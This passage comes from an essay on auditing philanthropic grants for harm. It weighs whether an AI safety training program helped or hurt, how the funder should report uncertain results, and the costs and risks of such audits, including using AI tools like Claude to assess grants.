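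Whether the program did more good than harm depends mostly on the 15 extra people who do safety work inside AI companies. Supporters would call them its main achievement. Some critics think such work mainly helps companies build and sell more powerful models.

If the 15 count as helpful, the program added 20 helpful workers and six harmful ones. It would be harmful overall only if each harmful worker did more than 3.3 times as much damage as a helpful worker did good. If the 15 count as harmful, the program added five helpful workers and 21 harmful ones, and it would be harmful overall if each harmful worker did more than about a quarter as much damage as a helpful worker did good. The lottery measures the careers well, but it can't show whether the 15 are helpful or harmful.

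The funder should therefore report in its public entry that the evaluator looked for harm and got no clear answer. It should give the estimate of six extra workers with its interval, state that the stopping rule wasn't triggered, and present the effect on AI progress as a rough guess. It should also give the overall balance under both views of company safety work. The funder's 30% forecast remains unsettled because ten extra people is well within the interval.

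A larger trial would narrow the range. If the program trained three more groups of the same size in the same way, the interval around the six would be half as wide, from 1 to 11.

### The case against such audits

Audits take money and, more importantly, expert time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, argues that dozens of philanthropists want to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few people who can vet projects. If those people spent their time auditing old grants, good new projects might go unfunded.

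But an audit doesn't need the same people, and it doesn't have to cover every grant. At $1,000 per person followed, auditing the training program would cost $200,000, or about 7% of the grant. It wouldn't make sense to spend that much auditing a $10,000 stipend, but it would be reasonable for a program that the funder may pay for again every year.

AI tools also make some of the work cheaper. GiveWell used them to analyze death rates in Congo and to process interviews there, with staff checking the analysis. Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past grants and thought Claude did a pretty good job. An auditor judging whether a grant helped AI companies should be more careful about relying on one such company's product for the verdict.

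Another worry is that staff will avoid ambitious projects if a harmful one could end up in a public database next to their name. Coefficient Giving's chief executive already sees a temptation to be more cautious as the organization grows, and caution can hurt people, as it did when countries delayed using the existing polio vaccine. Funders can reduce the problem by judging staff on what they knew when they made the grant, and by publishing harms alongside successes so that one bad result doesn't define a whole portfolio. But these steps only partly answer the worry, because there is little evidence on how funders behave once they publish harms.

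False precision is also a danger. A figure such as "nine hours slower to a day and a half faster" depends on an invented workforce and an assumption about how progress works, so it is less scientific than it looks. GiveWell drew a similar lesson from Tanzania. For grants that work through governments, it now wants to spend less time on cost-effectiveness models and more on questions such as how well the grantee and the government get along. An auditor can publish the counts and the comparison without converting them into a single harm score, and can leave the cell at "no clear answer" when there is no decent comparison.

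Funders that already consider harm before they make a grant could still record the harms they predict. Coefficient Giving seems to consider harm in advance, and a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described its grantmakers as fairly conscious of the risk of speeding up AI. But the polio partnership expected outbreaks after its vaccine switch and still failed to stop them. Predicting a harm is useful only if somebody later checks whether it happened. A funder that has thought about the risks has already done the hardest part of writing a harm hypothesis, so it would lose little by putting it on file.
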